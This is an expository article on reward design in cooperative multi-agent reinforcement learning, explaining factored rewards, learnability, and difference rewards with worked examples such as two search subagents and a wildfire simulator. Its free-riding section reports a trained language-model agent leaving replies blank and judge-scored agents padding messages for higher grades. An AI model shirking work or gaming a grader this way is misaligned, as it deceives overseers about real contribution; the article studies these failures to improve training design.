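# When an agent's own reward agrees with the team's goal: factoredness in cooperative multi-agent learning

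## What does it mean for an agent's reward to agree with the team's goal?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn to act together toward one goal. An agent is any program that observes something, chooses an action and learns from the consequences, such as a router that picks a path for data packets or a language model that searches the web for another language model. The designer can often score the team's result, for example by the traffic delivered or the quality of the final answer, but deciding what reward to give each agent is harder. If an agent's reward rises when the team's result gets worse, training will make that agent better at harming the team. Researchers call a reward factored if it rules out this conflict, and they call the property factoredness.

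In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Its policy is the rule that maps its observations so far to an action or to a probability for each possible action. Its return is the total reward over a run, often with later rewards discounted. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sorts learning methods into two families. Value-based methods estimate the return that will follow each action and use those estimates to choose actions. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself in the direction that raises the return.

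In principle, one learner could choose every agent's action. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents (ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion), so designers often let each agent learn its own policy. In the setting Amato describes, all the agents share a single joint reward. A designer can also use a team reward $G$, which scores the team's result and which the designer wants to maximise, and train each agent $i$ only on a local reward $g_i$. Choosing the local rewards is one way to handle credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent or action contributed to a shared result. Kagan Tumer, a computer scientist then at NASA's Ames Research Center, calls the version that concerns agents structural credit assignment and gives the example of robotic soccer, where many players' actions contribute to every goal.

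Teams of language models face the same problem. In one common arrangement, a language-model agent called the orchestrator divides a task among subagents, which each do their part and report back. In Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns*, the orchestrator also combines the results. Anthropic's Claude Research tool works this way. Its orchestrator plans a strategy for the user's request and launches several subagents that search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

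### Two search agents, two sources

Suppose an orchestrator sends out two search subagents, and each has time to read only one of two sources. Source A holds ten relevant facts, and source B holds six others. Each subagent chooses without seeing the other's choice and brings back every relevant fact in its source. The team reward $G$ is the number of distinct facts in the combined report, so a fact that both subagents bring back counts once. The obvious local reward for each subagent is the number of facts it found.

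| Agent 1 reads | Agent 2 reads | Agent 1's local reward | Agent 2's local reward | Team reward $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A | B | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| B | A | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| B | B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Agent 1 earns 10 at source A and 6 at source B whatever agent 2 does, so it learns to read A. Whether this helps the team depends on which source agent 2 reads. If agent 2 is at B, moving from B to A raises agent 1's reward from 6 to 10 and the team reward from 6 to 16. If agent 2 is at A, the same move still gives agent 1 four extra facts but lowers the team reward from 16 to 10. Agent 2 has the same rewards and also learns to read A, so the team finds 10 facts instead of the 16 it would find if the agents read different sources.

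Agent 1's reward does not reflect the difference between the two cases, because they differ only in their context. The context is everything held fixed when judging a single agent's choice, including what the other agents do.

### The definition

The question of which local rewards avoid this trap goes back to work by Tumer and the physicist David Wolpert at NASA Ames. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they considered large systems with little or no central control, such as constellations of satellites, communication networks and road traffic. They used "collective intelligence" for any such system that comes with a score for its whole history. They called that score the world utility and the agents' own rewards private utilities. Their *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains* (2001) describes the task as game theory run backwards. Game theory usually starts from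 the players' goals and predicts what will happen, whereas the designer of a team starts from the desired outcome and looks for goals that will produce it when competent learners pursue them. The designer also has more freedom than a government regulating an economy, which can only use laws and fines to modify the desires people already have. The designer writes the agents' goals from scratch, so there is no need for auctions or other devices to make the agents reveal what they want.

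Wolpert and Tumer considered requiring that any change which raises every agent's reward also raise the team reward $G$, but rejected this condition because road traffic satisfies it despite congestion. Local rewards that add up to $G$ always satisfy it. Suppose each driver's reward is higher for a shorter journey, and the team reward is the sum over all drivers. Any change that helps every driver then raises the total, even though the roads still become congested at rush hour.

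Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, give an example in which six drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has one stretch with a delay of 10 units for every car on it and another with a delay of 50 units plus one per car. With three cars on each route, every driver's total delay is 83 units. Then somebody builds a link that lets a driver use both of the 10-units-per-car stretches, and the link adds a delay of 10 units plus one per car. When each driver takes the path with the least delay, the traffic settles with two cars on each of the three possible paths, and every driver's total delay rises to 92 units.

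The harm begins with the first driver to take the link. By the cost formulas, that driver's own cost falls from 83 to 81. Two other drivers' costs fall by 1 each, because one fewer driver shares a stretch of their road, and the remaining three drivers' costs rise by 10 each, because one more driver shares a stretch of theirs. The total rises from 498 to 524. So even though the drivers' costs add up exactly to the team's cost, a change that lowers one driver's cost can raise the total. The rejected condition doesn't prevent this because it covers only changes that benefit everyone, and a learning agent makes changes that benefit itself even when they harm others.

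Wolpert and Tumer therefore compare only situations that differ in one agent's part. Write $z$ and $z'$ for two states of the whole team that are identical except for what agent $i$ does. The local reward $g_i$ is factored if, for every such pair,

$$\operatorname{sgn}\,[\,g_i(z)-g_i(z')\,] = \operatorname{sgn}\,[\,G(z)-G(z')\,].$$

The sign function $\operatorname{sgn}$ is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative ones and 0 for zero. The condition means that, whatever change agent $i$ makes, its own reward rises if the team reward rises, falls if it falls, and stays the same if it stays the same. The system is factored when this holds for every agent. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer apply the same test to groups of agents that share a local reward, using the group's joint behaviour in place of the single agent's.

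The payment per fact found fails this test with agent 2 at A, and a single failure is enough.

In the original version, a state is an entire history, so when agent $i$ acts differently at one moment, the comparison includes the later consequences and how the other agents respond. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teams that act in a fixed order, including teams of language models, compares the agent's actions with all the teammates' actions held fixed. The two versions agree for the two search agents, who choose without seeing each other's choice. They can differ when a later agent reads what an earlier one wrote, since a different report from the first would probably have led the second to act differently. According to *COSAC*, a factored reward is a valid thing for an agent to optimise in place of the team reward.

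The condition admits a large family of rewards. Wolpert and Tumer prove that a local reward is factored exactly when it can take the form

$$g_i = \Phi_i(\text{context},\, G),$$

where the function $\Phi_i$ increases with $G$ in every context. How it increases may vary from one context to the next. One could, for instance, pay agent 1 the team reward plus 100 when agent 2 is at A, and five times the team reward when agent 2 is at B. With agent 2 at A, agent 1 then earns 110 for reading A and 116 for reading B. With agent 2 at B, it earns 80 for A and 30 for B. This is an odd scheme, but it is factored, because in both contexts the better-paid choice is the one that gives the team more facts. It does pay agent 1 more when both agents read A (110, for a team reward of 10) than when agent 1 reads A and agent 2 reads B (80, for a team reward of 16). The definition ignores that comparison, because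 agent 1 did the same thing in both cases.

The word "factored" has another, unrelated use in the same field. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an environment in which actions lead to new states and rewards. It is factored if its transitions and rewards break up into pieces that each depend on only a few variables. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word this way for agents on a graph, where each agent's local transitions and rewards depend on its neighbours. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) approximates the overall reward as a sum of local rewards that each depend on a few variables. This kind of factoring does not ensure that any agent's reward agrees with the team's goal. For example, the drivers' costs add up exactly to the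 total, but they are not factored in Wolpert and Tumer's sense.

### When a reward agrees only some of the time

A local reward that fails the definition may fail it rarely or almost always, and a designer choosing between imperfect rewards will care which. Wolpert and Tumer already spoke of a degree of factoredness in 1999. The form in use here comes from Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multiagent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*. Take a state $z$ and list the alternatives $z'$ that differ from it only in agent $i$'s part. The degree of factoredness at $z$ is

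$$F_{g_i}(z)=\frac{\text{number of } z' \text{ for which } (g_i(z)-g_i(z'))\,(G(z)-G(z'))>0}{\text{number of } z'}.$$

The product is positive when the two differences have the same sign, so the fraction is the share of agent $i$'s possible changes that move its own reward and the team reward in the same direction. Agogino and Tumer intended such measures for selecting rewards before doing full training runs. *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008) reports that their method of visualising reward quality found good rewards for a team of simulated rovers about a hundred times faster than running the full simulation.

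Each search agent has only one alternative, so the degree of factoredness at any single state is either 0 or 1. For agent 1, rewarded per fact, it is 0 when agent 2 is at A and 1 when agent 2 is at B, so the average over the two contexts is 1/2. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2022) builds this averaging into the formula by summing over $z$ as well as $z'$. The states in each pair must still differ only in one agent's part for the sum to measure factoredness. If the sum also included pairs in which agent 2 moved, the odd but fully factored scheme above would score below 1 because it gives a reward of 110 in one context and 80 in another.

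A change that leaves both rewards unchanged satisfies the definition, but it does not count as agreement in the formula because the product is zero. In a task where many actions make no difference to the result, even the team reward itself would therefore score below 1.

For the two search agents, a degree of factoredness of 1/2 greatly overstates how well their rewards serve the team. The average gives both contexts equal weight, but the learners do not encounter them equally often. Each agent drifts toward A, and once both are there, every further comparison either can make falls in the context where its reward opposes the team's. More generally, Wolpert and Tumer advise designers to put increasing emphasis on a high degree of factoredness as the agents approach a state where none gains by changing alone, so that the team does not settle in the wrong state.

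### What the definition does not require

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to give every agent the team reward $G$, since $G$ always agrees with itself. But the agents' rewards do not have to be equal or on the same scale, as the odd scheme shows.

The agents' rewards also don't have to add up to $G$, and the drivers' costs showed that adding up doesn't guarantee factoredness. In the search example, whether rewards that add up are factored can depend on how many facts each source holds. Suppose two agents who bring back the same fact split the credit for it, so their rewards always sum to the team reward. With agent 2 at A, agent 1 earns 5 for reading A and 6 for reading B, so B is better for both agent 1 and the team. With agent 2 at B, agent 1 earns 10 at A and 3 at B, so A is better for both. The split reward is factored. Now suppose source A holds fourteen facts instead of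 ten. With agent 2 at A, agent 1 earns 7 for reading A and still 6 for reading B, but the team gets 14 facts if agent 1 reads A and 20 if it reads B. The rewards still sum to the team reward, but they are no longer factored, because agent 1 earns more from the choice that is worse for the team.

Wolpert and Tumer also deliberately left out the effect of an agent's change on other agents' rewards, and any change by several agents at once. A system can be factored even if a change that helps both an agent and the team greatly reduces a teammate's reward. Simultaneous changes matter when, for example, both search agents start at B, where the team has six facts. Either agent can raise that to sixteen by moving to A alone, and a factored reward will increase if it does. If both move together, the team gets ten. Each agent's reward favored the move that was best if the other stayed at B, which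 is one reason a team with fully factored rewards can still end up with a poor result.

The definition also concerns only the direction in which a reward changes. In a team of a hundred agents, a reward equal to $G$ agrees perfectly with the team's goal, but most of its variation comes from the other ninety-nine. Wolpert and Tumer use a separate property, learnability, to describe how easily an agent can detect its own effect on its reward.

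## Why not pay every agent the team reward, or only for its own work?

A designer can avoid inventing new rewards by giving every agent the team reward $G$, which is always factored but hard to learn from in a large team. The designer can also grade each agent on its own part of the work. That grade is easy to learn from but, like the payment per fact, may not be factored.

Learnability measures how strongly a reward responds to the agent's own choices compared with the choices of others. Write $z_i$ for agent $i$'s part of the state $z$, and $z_{-i}$ for everyone else's part. Agogino and Tumer take a second state $z'$ and compare two changes in the local reward:

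$$L_i(g_i; z, z')=\frac{|\,g_i(z_i,z_{-i})-g_i(z'_i,z_{-i})\,|}{|\,g_i(z_i,z_{-i})-g_i(z_i,z'_{-i})\,|}.$$

The numerator is the change in the reward when only agent $i$ switches to its part of $z'$, and the denominator is the change when only the others switch. Wolpert and Tumer earlier used a version that averages the numerator and the denominator separately over many alternatives, and they describe the two as signal and noise. Multiplying a reward by a constant or adding a constant to it leaves the ratio unchanged, so scaling up the team reward a hundredfold does not make it easier to learn from.

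When agent 1 reads source A and agent 2 reads source B, the team reward is 16. The team reward falls by 10 if agent 1 switches and by 6 if agent 2 switches, so its learnability for agent 1 is 10/6, or about 1.7. Agent 1's payment per fact found changes by 4 when agent 1 switches and doesn't change when agent 2 does, so its learnability is infinite. With only two agents, though, the team reward is clear enough that agents learning from it should end up reading different sources.

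### How the noise grows with the team

Suppose each of $N$ search agents chooses between two sources, one with a single relevant fact and one with none, and no fact appears in more than one source. The team reward is the number of facts found. While the agents still choose at random, each contributes 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 1/4. Because the contributions are independent, their variances add. The team reward therefore has a variance of $N/4$, and each agent accounts for $1/N$ of it, or 1% in a team of 100.

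To find the better source, an agent can compare the average team reward over $m$ runs with one source and $m$ runs with the other. The true gap is 1. The other agents' choices add an error to the measured gap, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{2m}}.$$

To keep this error to at most half the gap, the agent needs $m=2(N-1)$ runs with each source. That is 2 runs in a team of two, 18 in a team of ten and 198 in a team of a hundred. An agent rewarded only for its own fact needs to try each source only once. All the agents can learn from the same runs, but each run takes the work of $N$ agents, so the total work grows with the square of the team's size.

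Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove that any method that learns only from the team reward needs, in the worst case, a number of trials that grows roughly linearly with the number of agents. In their hard case, each of $n$ agents has one right and one wrong action, and the team reward is the share of agents that chose right. A trial therefore returns one of only $n+1$ values, and $m$ trials can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ different records. There are $2^n$ possible sets of right actions, and any one policy comes close to the best result for only a tiny fraction of them. The learner needs enough possible records to tell these sets apart, so $m$ must grow about as fast as $n/\log n$. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, their formula gives at least 2,780 days.

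Bagnell and Ng show that if the learner can also see each agent's own reward, the number of trials need only grow with the logarithm of $n$, provided that each agent directly influences only a few neighbours and the agents explore enough. Their method uses these local rewards as data for a model of the whole system, then looks for the joint policy with the highest total reward, rather than training each agent to maximise its own.

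The noise grows in much the same way for policy-gradient methods. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, split the variance of agent $i$'s gradient estimate $\hat g^i$ into a part from the agent's own exploration and a part from everyone else's:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g^{i})\approx\sigma^2_{\text{self}}+(N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}.$$

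They checked this in a one-step game in which $N$ agents each assign a unit of demand to one of $N$ resources and all share a penalty for congestion. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. They call the growth almost linear, but it seems a little steeper, since 300 times as many agents gave 640 times the variance. To keep the error constant, a designer has to collect more runs per update as the team grows.

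Much of this noise comes from teammates whom the agent cannot affect. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) treats the group's reward as a sum of individual rewards. For each teammate, agent $i$'s gradient then includes an estimate of how much agent $i$'s action changed that teammate's future reward. Each estimate adds error, even when the true effect is zero.

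Learning can be even harder if the team scores only when every agent is right at once. When ten agents choose at random between two actions and only one joint choice scores, they score in one run out of 1,024 on average and learn nothing from the others. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) finds that, in a simple case with binary actions, the probability of a gradient step in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The variance of the gradient also falls in that example, so low variance alone doesn't mean a reward is easy to learn from.

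Factored rewards can differ greatly in how easily agents learn from them. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari gave each of 20 agents one item to pack, with the team trying to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents that learned from the team reward (a smoothed version of the bin count) used an average of 7.84 bins and never came within one bin of the best result. With a difference reward, which is the team reward minus what the team would have scored had the agent taken a fixed default action, the same learners used an average of 3.32 bins and came within one bin of the best result in 72% of runs. Both rewards are factored, so the gap comes from learnability. Because the runs were short, they are better evidence of how fast the agents learn than of how well they would eventually do. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed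 Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer found that the team reward also did poorly in all six versions of a problem in which 60 agents choose which nights to visit a bar, where enjoyment drops if too few or too many turn up.

### Reinforced mistakes and free-riding

A shared reward can easily reinforce a mistake in a single run. In the team of a hundred search agents, the average score is 50. When one agent reads its empty source, the team still scores above 50 in 42% of runs, compared with 50% when the agent reads the source with the fact. A learner that makes an action more likely whenever the team scores above average will therefore strengthen the wrong choice in 42% of the runs in which the agent makes it. Over many runs, the learner will still come to favor the right choice, but only because of the eight-point difference.

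An agent free-rides when it contributes almost nothing and still receives the same reward as the teammates who did the work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free-riding among the recurring failures of language-model teams. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) warns that a shared final reward can encourage free-riding.

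People free-ride because effort is a burden and they get only part of the benefit. An agent whose reward is exactly $G$ has no such incentive, because anything it adds to the team's result raises its own reward by the same amount. But this is hard for the agent to learn. Suppose one agent can answer 75% of questions correctly alone, and a second agent's help raises this to 78%. If the second agent sends an empty reply, it still gets the full reward three times out of four. By the standard used above, with an error no larger than half the gap, it would take about 1,600 runs with help and 1,600 without to detect that helping is better. Even a slight bias elsewhere in the training towards short replies or few turns can outweigh those three points.

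Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a pressure of this sort in ReMA, a method for training a team of two language-model agents. One agent plans and the other does the detailed reasoning, and every turn receives the same credit from the final outcome. After training, the reasoning agent often left its reply blank or just summarised the plan. The researchers measured each reply's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the predicted next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence fell markedly during training. The team's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, went from 75.0 to 74.4, a difference of three problems, so the measured influence is much stronger evidence than the score.

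Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a term in the training objective that divides each run's contribution by its number of turns. If a short run and a long run from the same starting point both succeed, the short one tends to produce the larger update. Early in training, runs with a lazy agent had fewer turns. Removing the term reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. The shared reward therefore isn't the only cause, and fixing free-riding may require changing the training objective as well as the rewards.

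### Why a reward usually can't be both factored and free of noise

Ideally, an agent's reward would always agree with the team reward $G$ and depend only on the agent's own choices. Wolpert and Tumer show that in general no such reward exists. Learnability is infinite everywhere only if nothing the other agents do can change the reward. In their counterexample, two agents each choose a positive or negative number, and $G$ is the product of the two. Raising agent 1's number increases $G$ if agent 2's number is positive and decreases it if agent 2's number is negative. A reward that depends only on agent 1's number changes in the same way in both cases, so it must disagree with $G$ in at least one of them.

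In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert state more generally that a team usually cannot both be factored and have infinite learnability for all of its agents. The result doesn't depend on how the agents learn, but it assumes that each reward must agree with $G$ in every context and that the noise must be exactly zero. A designer who can accept some noise has many more rewards to choose from. The difference reward in the bin-packing task, for example, was factored and still far easier to learn from than $G$. Because the result holds only "usually", there may also be teams in which a purely local reward is factored.

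### When is a grade for the agent's own work enough?

Suppose agent $i$'s reward is a function $\psi_i$ of its own action alone. For this reward to be factored, every pair of actions $a$ and $b$ and every context $c$ must satisfy

$$\operatorname{sgn}[\psi_i(a)-\psi_i(b)]=\operatorname{sgn}[G(a,c)-G(b,c)].$$

The context $c$ doesn't appear on the left, so the sign on the right must be the same in every context. If action $a$ is better for the team than $b$ in one context, it must be better in all of them, and if they tie in one context, they must tie in all of them. Conversely, if $G$ ranks the agent's actions the same way in every context, the designer can pick any context $c_0$ and set $\psi_i(a)=G(a,c_0)$, which is factored and depends only on the agent's own action. A purely local reward can therefore be factored exactly when $G$ ranks that agent's actions in the same order whatever the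 others do.

The team reward has to rank an agent's actions in the same order whatever the other agents do, but the size of the gains can vary. If the two agents in the product example may choose only positive numbers, a larger number from agent 1 always raises the product, by a lot when agent 2's number is large and by a little when it is small, so paying agent 1 according to its own number is factored.

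In the original search example, the ranking of agent 1's two sources reverses when agent 2 switches sources, because agent 1 should always read the one agent 2 doesn't. Every local reward therefore fails here, not just a reward per fact. A local reward that is higher for A is wrong when agent 2 reads A, one that is higher for B is wrong when agent 2 reads B, and one that is equal for both never reflects the difference in their value to the team.

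Now each agent has its own pair of sources, with no fact in common. Agent 1 chooses between A, with ten facts, and B, with six. Agent 2 chooses between C, with eight, and D, with three.

| Agent 2 reads | $G$ if agent 1 reads A | $G$ if agent 1 reads B | Gain from reading A |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| D | 13 | 9 | 4 |

Agent 1 should always read A and agent 2 should always read C, whatever the other does. Paying per fact gives both agents the right ranking without noise.

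A small overlap does no harm. If $k$ of the facts in C also appear in A, then when agent 2 reads C, the team's gain from agent 1 reading A rather than B falls from 4 to $4-k$. The per-fact reward remains factored as long as A and C share fewer than four facts. With exactly four, the team no longer benefits from agent 1 choosing A, and with five or more, that choice hurts the team. A designer can therefore grade subagents separately even if their work overlaps somewhat, as long as the overlap never reverses which of an agent's choices is better for the team.

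The exact condition is too strict for most delegated work because it rules out ties in the team reward. If the team's result is pass or fail, and the other subagents have already secured the pass, better work by one subagent raises its own grade but leaves the team reward unchanged, so its grade is not factored under the definition. But the subagent gains nothing by harming the team, and at worst it wastes some effort. In practice, a purely local grade is safe if raising one part's grade never makes the whole worse.

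Translating separate chapters of a manual comes close to meeting this test if the team's score counts correctly translated sentences. It fails if the score also covers consistent terminology, because a better word in one chapter may clash with the word used in every other chapter. Subagents writing code for the same program can also fail it, when one improves a function but breaks code that depends on it. A length limit on the final report creates a similar conflict, since one subagent's extra facts may push out more important ones from another.

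The grade also has to measure how good an agent's part is. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, agents tend to make their messages longer when a judge model scores those messages. A longer message can earn a higher grade without helping the team, even if the subtasks are perfectly separate.

An agent's actions can also affect teammates outside the group its local reward covers. Bagnell and Ng tested agents that reboot computers arranged in a ring, where a computer is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed. Agents rewarded only for their own neighbourhood needed about the same number of examples at every team size, up to more than a hundred agents. With the team reward, the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to team size. However, the agents trained on local rewards were not guaranteed to reach the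 best joint policy.

An orchestrator can sometimes make local grades safe by how it divides the task. If it sends agent 1 to source A and agent 2 to source B, and grades each on the relevant facts it extracts from its assigned source, neither agent can earn anything by duplicating the other's work. The orchestrator now chooses which source each agent reads, so its own reward has to depend on the combined report.

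## How do difference rewards isolate one agent's contribution?

A difference reward pays an agent for how much better the team did than it would have done without that agent, or with the agent taking some default action. Let $c_i$ be a fixed replacement for agent $i$'s part of the state, standing for its absence or for the default. The difference reward is

$$D_i(z)=G(z)-G(z_{-i},c_i).$$

This reward is always factored. If $z$ and $z'$ differ only in agent $i$'s part, then $z_{-i}$ is the same in both, and so is the subtracted term. Therefore

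$$D_i(z)-D_i(z')=G(z)-G(z').$$

Any change by agent $i$ changes its own reward and the team reward by exactly the same amount, which is more than factoredness requires. The proof holds whatever $G$ measures and for any replacement the designer picks, as long as agent $i$'s choice can't affect the replacement.

For the two search agents, let removal mean that the agent brings back nothing.

| Agent 2 reads | Agent 1 reads | Team reward $G$ | Team reward without agent 1 | Difference reward $D_1$ |
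|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A | B | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| B | A | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| B | B | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The per-fact reward gave agent 1 ten for reading A regardless of what agent 2 did. Under the difference reward, agent 1 earns ten for reading A only if agent 2 is at B. If agent 2 is at A, agent 1 earns more by reading B.

If both agents read A, each earns 0 even though the team has ten facts, because the team would still have all ten if either agent were removed. When a task needs several agents at once, an agent can also earn 0 for a useful first move, because its action achieves nothing until the others join in.

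The same subtraction deters the driver who took the new link in the traffic example. With all six drivers on the old routes, their total delay is 498 units. Without this driver, it would be 393, so the driver's difference reward is −105. Taking the link shortens the driver's own journey but raises the total delay to 524, which lowers the difference reward to −131. The difference reward counts the delay the driver causes others as well as its own. In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert point out its resemblance to the congestion tolls that the economist William Vickrey proposed.

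### Why the subtraction makes learning easier

In a large team, much of the team reward usually has nothing to do with any one agent. Suppose $G$ splits into a part $f$ that depends on agent $i$ and a few nearby teammates, and a part $h$ that agent $i$ can't influence:

$$G(z)=f(z_i,z_{\text{near}})+h(z_{-i}).$$

The difference reward is then

$$D_i(z)=f(z_i,z_{\text{near}})-f(c_i,z_{\text{near}}),$$

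and $h$ has disappeared. In the team of a hundred search agents with no facts in common, $D_i$ is just the 0 or 1 fact that agent $i$ found. The agent needs one run with each source to find the better one, where the team reward needed 198.

The subtraction doesn't help every team, though. With only the two search agents and sources A and B, everything agent 2 does affects the value of agent 1's choice, so there is no separate part of the reward to cancel. If agent 2 chooses at random, the variance this causes in the team reward is 9 when agent 1 reads A and 25 when it reads B, an average of 17. For the difference reward, the variance is 25 when agent 1 reads A and 9 when it reads B, so the average is still 17. If the team also has 98 agents who each find one fact or none elsewhere, the average variance of the team reward rises to 41.5, while that of the difference reward stays at 17.

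A crowded beach shows how much can cancel even when all the agents compete. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had 100 agents choose among five sections of a beach. A section with $x$ visitors adds $xe^{-x/7}$ to the team reward, which is highest at seven visitors. An agent's difference reward is

$$xe^{-x/7}-(x-1)e^{-(x-1)/7},$$

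where $x$ is the number of visitors on its own section. The other four sections cancel.

With 100 agents, the best arrangement puts seven on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth. Suppose one of the 72 moves to a section with seven. A local reward equal to the total enjoyment on the agent's section would jump from 0.002 to 2.55. But the team reward falls by about 0.024, because an eighth visitor makes the section slightly less enjoyable for everyone there. The difference reward falls by the same amount, so the agent has a reason to stay in the crowd. Devlin and colleagues found that when each agent made one choice per episode, the local reward did poorly, the team reward did significantly better, and the difference reward did significantly better again.

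### What should the designer subtract?

The proof of factoredness works for any subtracted term that agent $i$ can't influence. Wolpert and Tumer computed this term by replacing the agent's action with a fixed value, a step they called clamping. They named the resulting reward the Wonderful Life utility, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never existed. The fixed value may represent the agent's absence, one of its real actions, or an impossible mixture, such as a third of each of three actions.

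The Aristocrat utility avoids the choice of a default by subtracting the average result over the agent's own actions:

$$AU_i(z)=G(z)-\sum_a p_i(a)\,G(z_{-i},a),$$

where $p_i(a)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a$. For the search agents, the options compare as follows, with both agents equally likely to read either source. The last column gives the variance that agent 2's choice causes in agent 1's reward, averaged over agent 1's two choices.

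| Subtracted from $G$ | Agent 2 at A, agent 1 reads A | Agent 2 at A, agent 1 reads B | Agent 2 at B, agent 1 reads A | Agent 2 at B, agent 1 reads B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (team reward) | 10 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 17 |
| Result without agent 1 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| Result with agent 1 at A | 0 | 6 | 0 | −10 | 32 |
| Result with agent 1 at B | −6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Average of A and B (Aristocrat) | −3 | 3 | 5 | −5 | 16 |

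In every row, the reward ranks agent 1's choices correctly. When agent 2 is at A, reading B is better by 6, and when agent 2 is at B, reading A is better by 10. For each position of agent 2, changing the default shifts the rewards for both of agent 1's choices by the same amount, which affects the noise but not the ranking. A default of reading A nearly doubles the variance, because agent 1 then always gets 0 for reading A and all the variation from agent 2 is in its reward for reading B.

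The Aristocrat utility has the least noise in the table. More generally, Tumer and Wolpert show that, under mild approximations, subtracting the average gives the highest learnability of any difference reward. They tested the Aristocrat utility on a problem in which each agent decides whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set, and the goal is to bring the average error of the chosen devices as close to zero as possible. With 1,000 agents and 200 time steps, it did up to twenty times better than a simple search. As the number of devices grew, the Wonderful Life utility improved only about as fast as random choice, so the choice of subtracted term can matter a great deal in practice.

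The Aristocrat utility uses an average that depends on the agent's own action probabilities, so when the agent learns and changes its behaviour, the old average becomes wrong. Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert call this a self-consistency problem. It can be worked around, but they often found it easier to clamp the agent to a fixed action close to its average one, which usually gives higher learnability than removing the agent. COMA, a method from 2018, recalculates the average from the agent's current policy, using a learned prediction of the team's return.

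### The cost of evaluating what never happened

The designer can observe $G(z)$ but not $G(z_{-i},c_i)$, because the team was never in that second state. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) notes that the designer needs either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. Computing the difference rewards for $N$ agents then takes $N+1$ evaluations of $G$ per state. The Aristocrat utility takes more, because $G$ must be evaluated for every action each agent could have taken. For eight agents with 20 actions each, that is 153 evaluations instead of nine. The number doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents, because the other agents' actions stay fixed.

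*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a simulator built to isolate each agent's contribution. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire that spreads randomly over a 64-by-64 grid. After each step, the program restores the fire to its state at the start of the step and reruns the step without one agent's treatment of the ground. The extra burning in the rerun is that agent's difference reward.

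Moghaddasi trained teams on each reward with eight random seeds and tested them on 30 new fires. The burn score measures how long cells burned, averaged over the map. It was 26.6% with the team reward, 24.7% with a local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire, and 20.9% with the difference reward. The difference reward beat both alternatives with every seed. Its lead grew when the rules were changed so that ground crews had to refill their water and could start a firebreak from burned ground. The scores were then 21.2%, 17.5% and 11.3%, in the same order. All the rewards got the same number of training steps, so the comparison leaves out the extra simulation that the difference reward requires.

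The replay has to use the same random events as the original. Otherwise the difference also includes luck, such as a spark that crossed a gap in only one of the runs. In an earlier version of the benchmark, using new random events for the rerun made the variance of the difference reward 934 times larger, and about 47% of the values were negative, although no treatment can increase burning. Moghaddasi compared three ways of removing the agent's contribution: deleting the treatment, repeating the agent's move without the treatment, and keeping the agent where it was. All three gave the same immediate reward in all 256 cases compared.

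Sometimes a designer can calculate the counterfactual without a rerun. Wolpert and Lawson, in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, consider systems whose final state is a matrix $C$ times the initial state $z_0$. If agent $i$ started with the value $a_i$, then setting that value to zero changes the final state from $Cz_0$ to

$$Cz_0-a_i\,C_{\cdot i},$$

where $C_{\cdot i}$ is the column of $C$ that belongs to agent $i$. One real run therefore provides the counterfactuals for all the agents. For more complicated systems they use approximations, which work less reliably.

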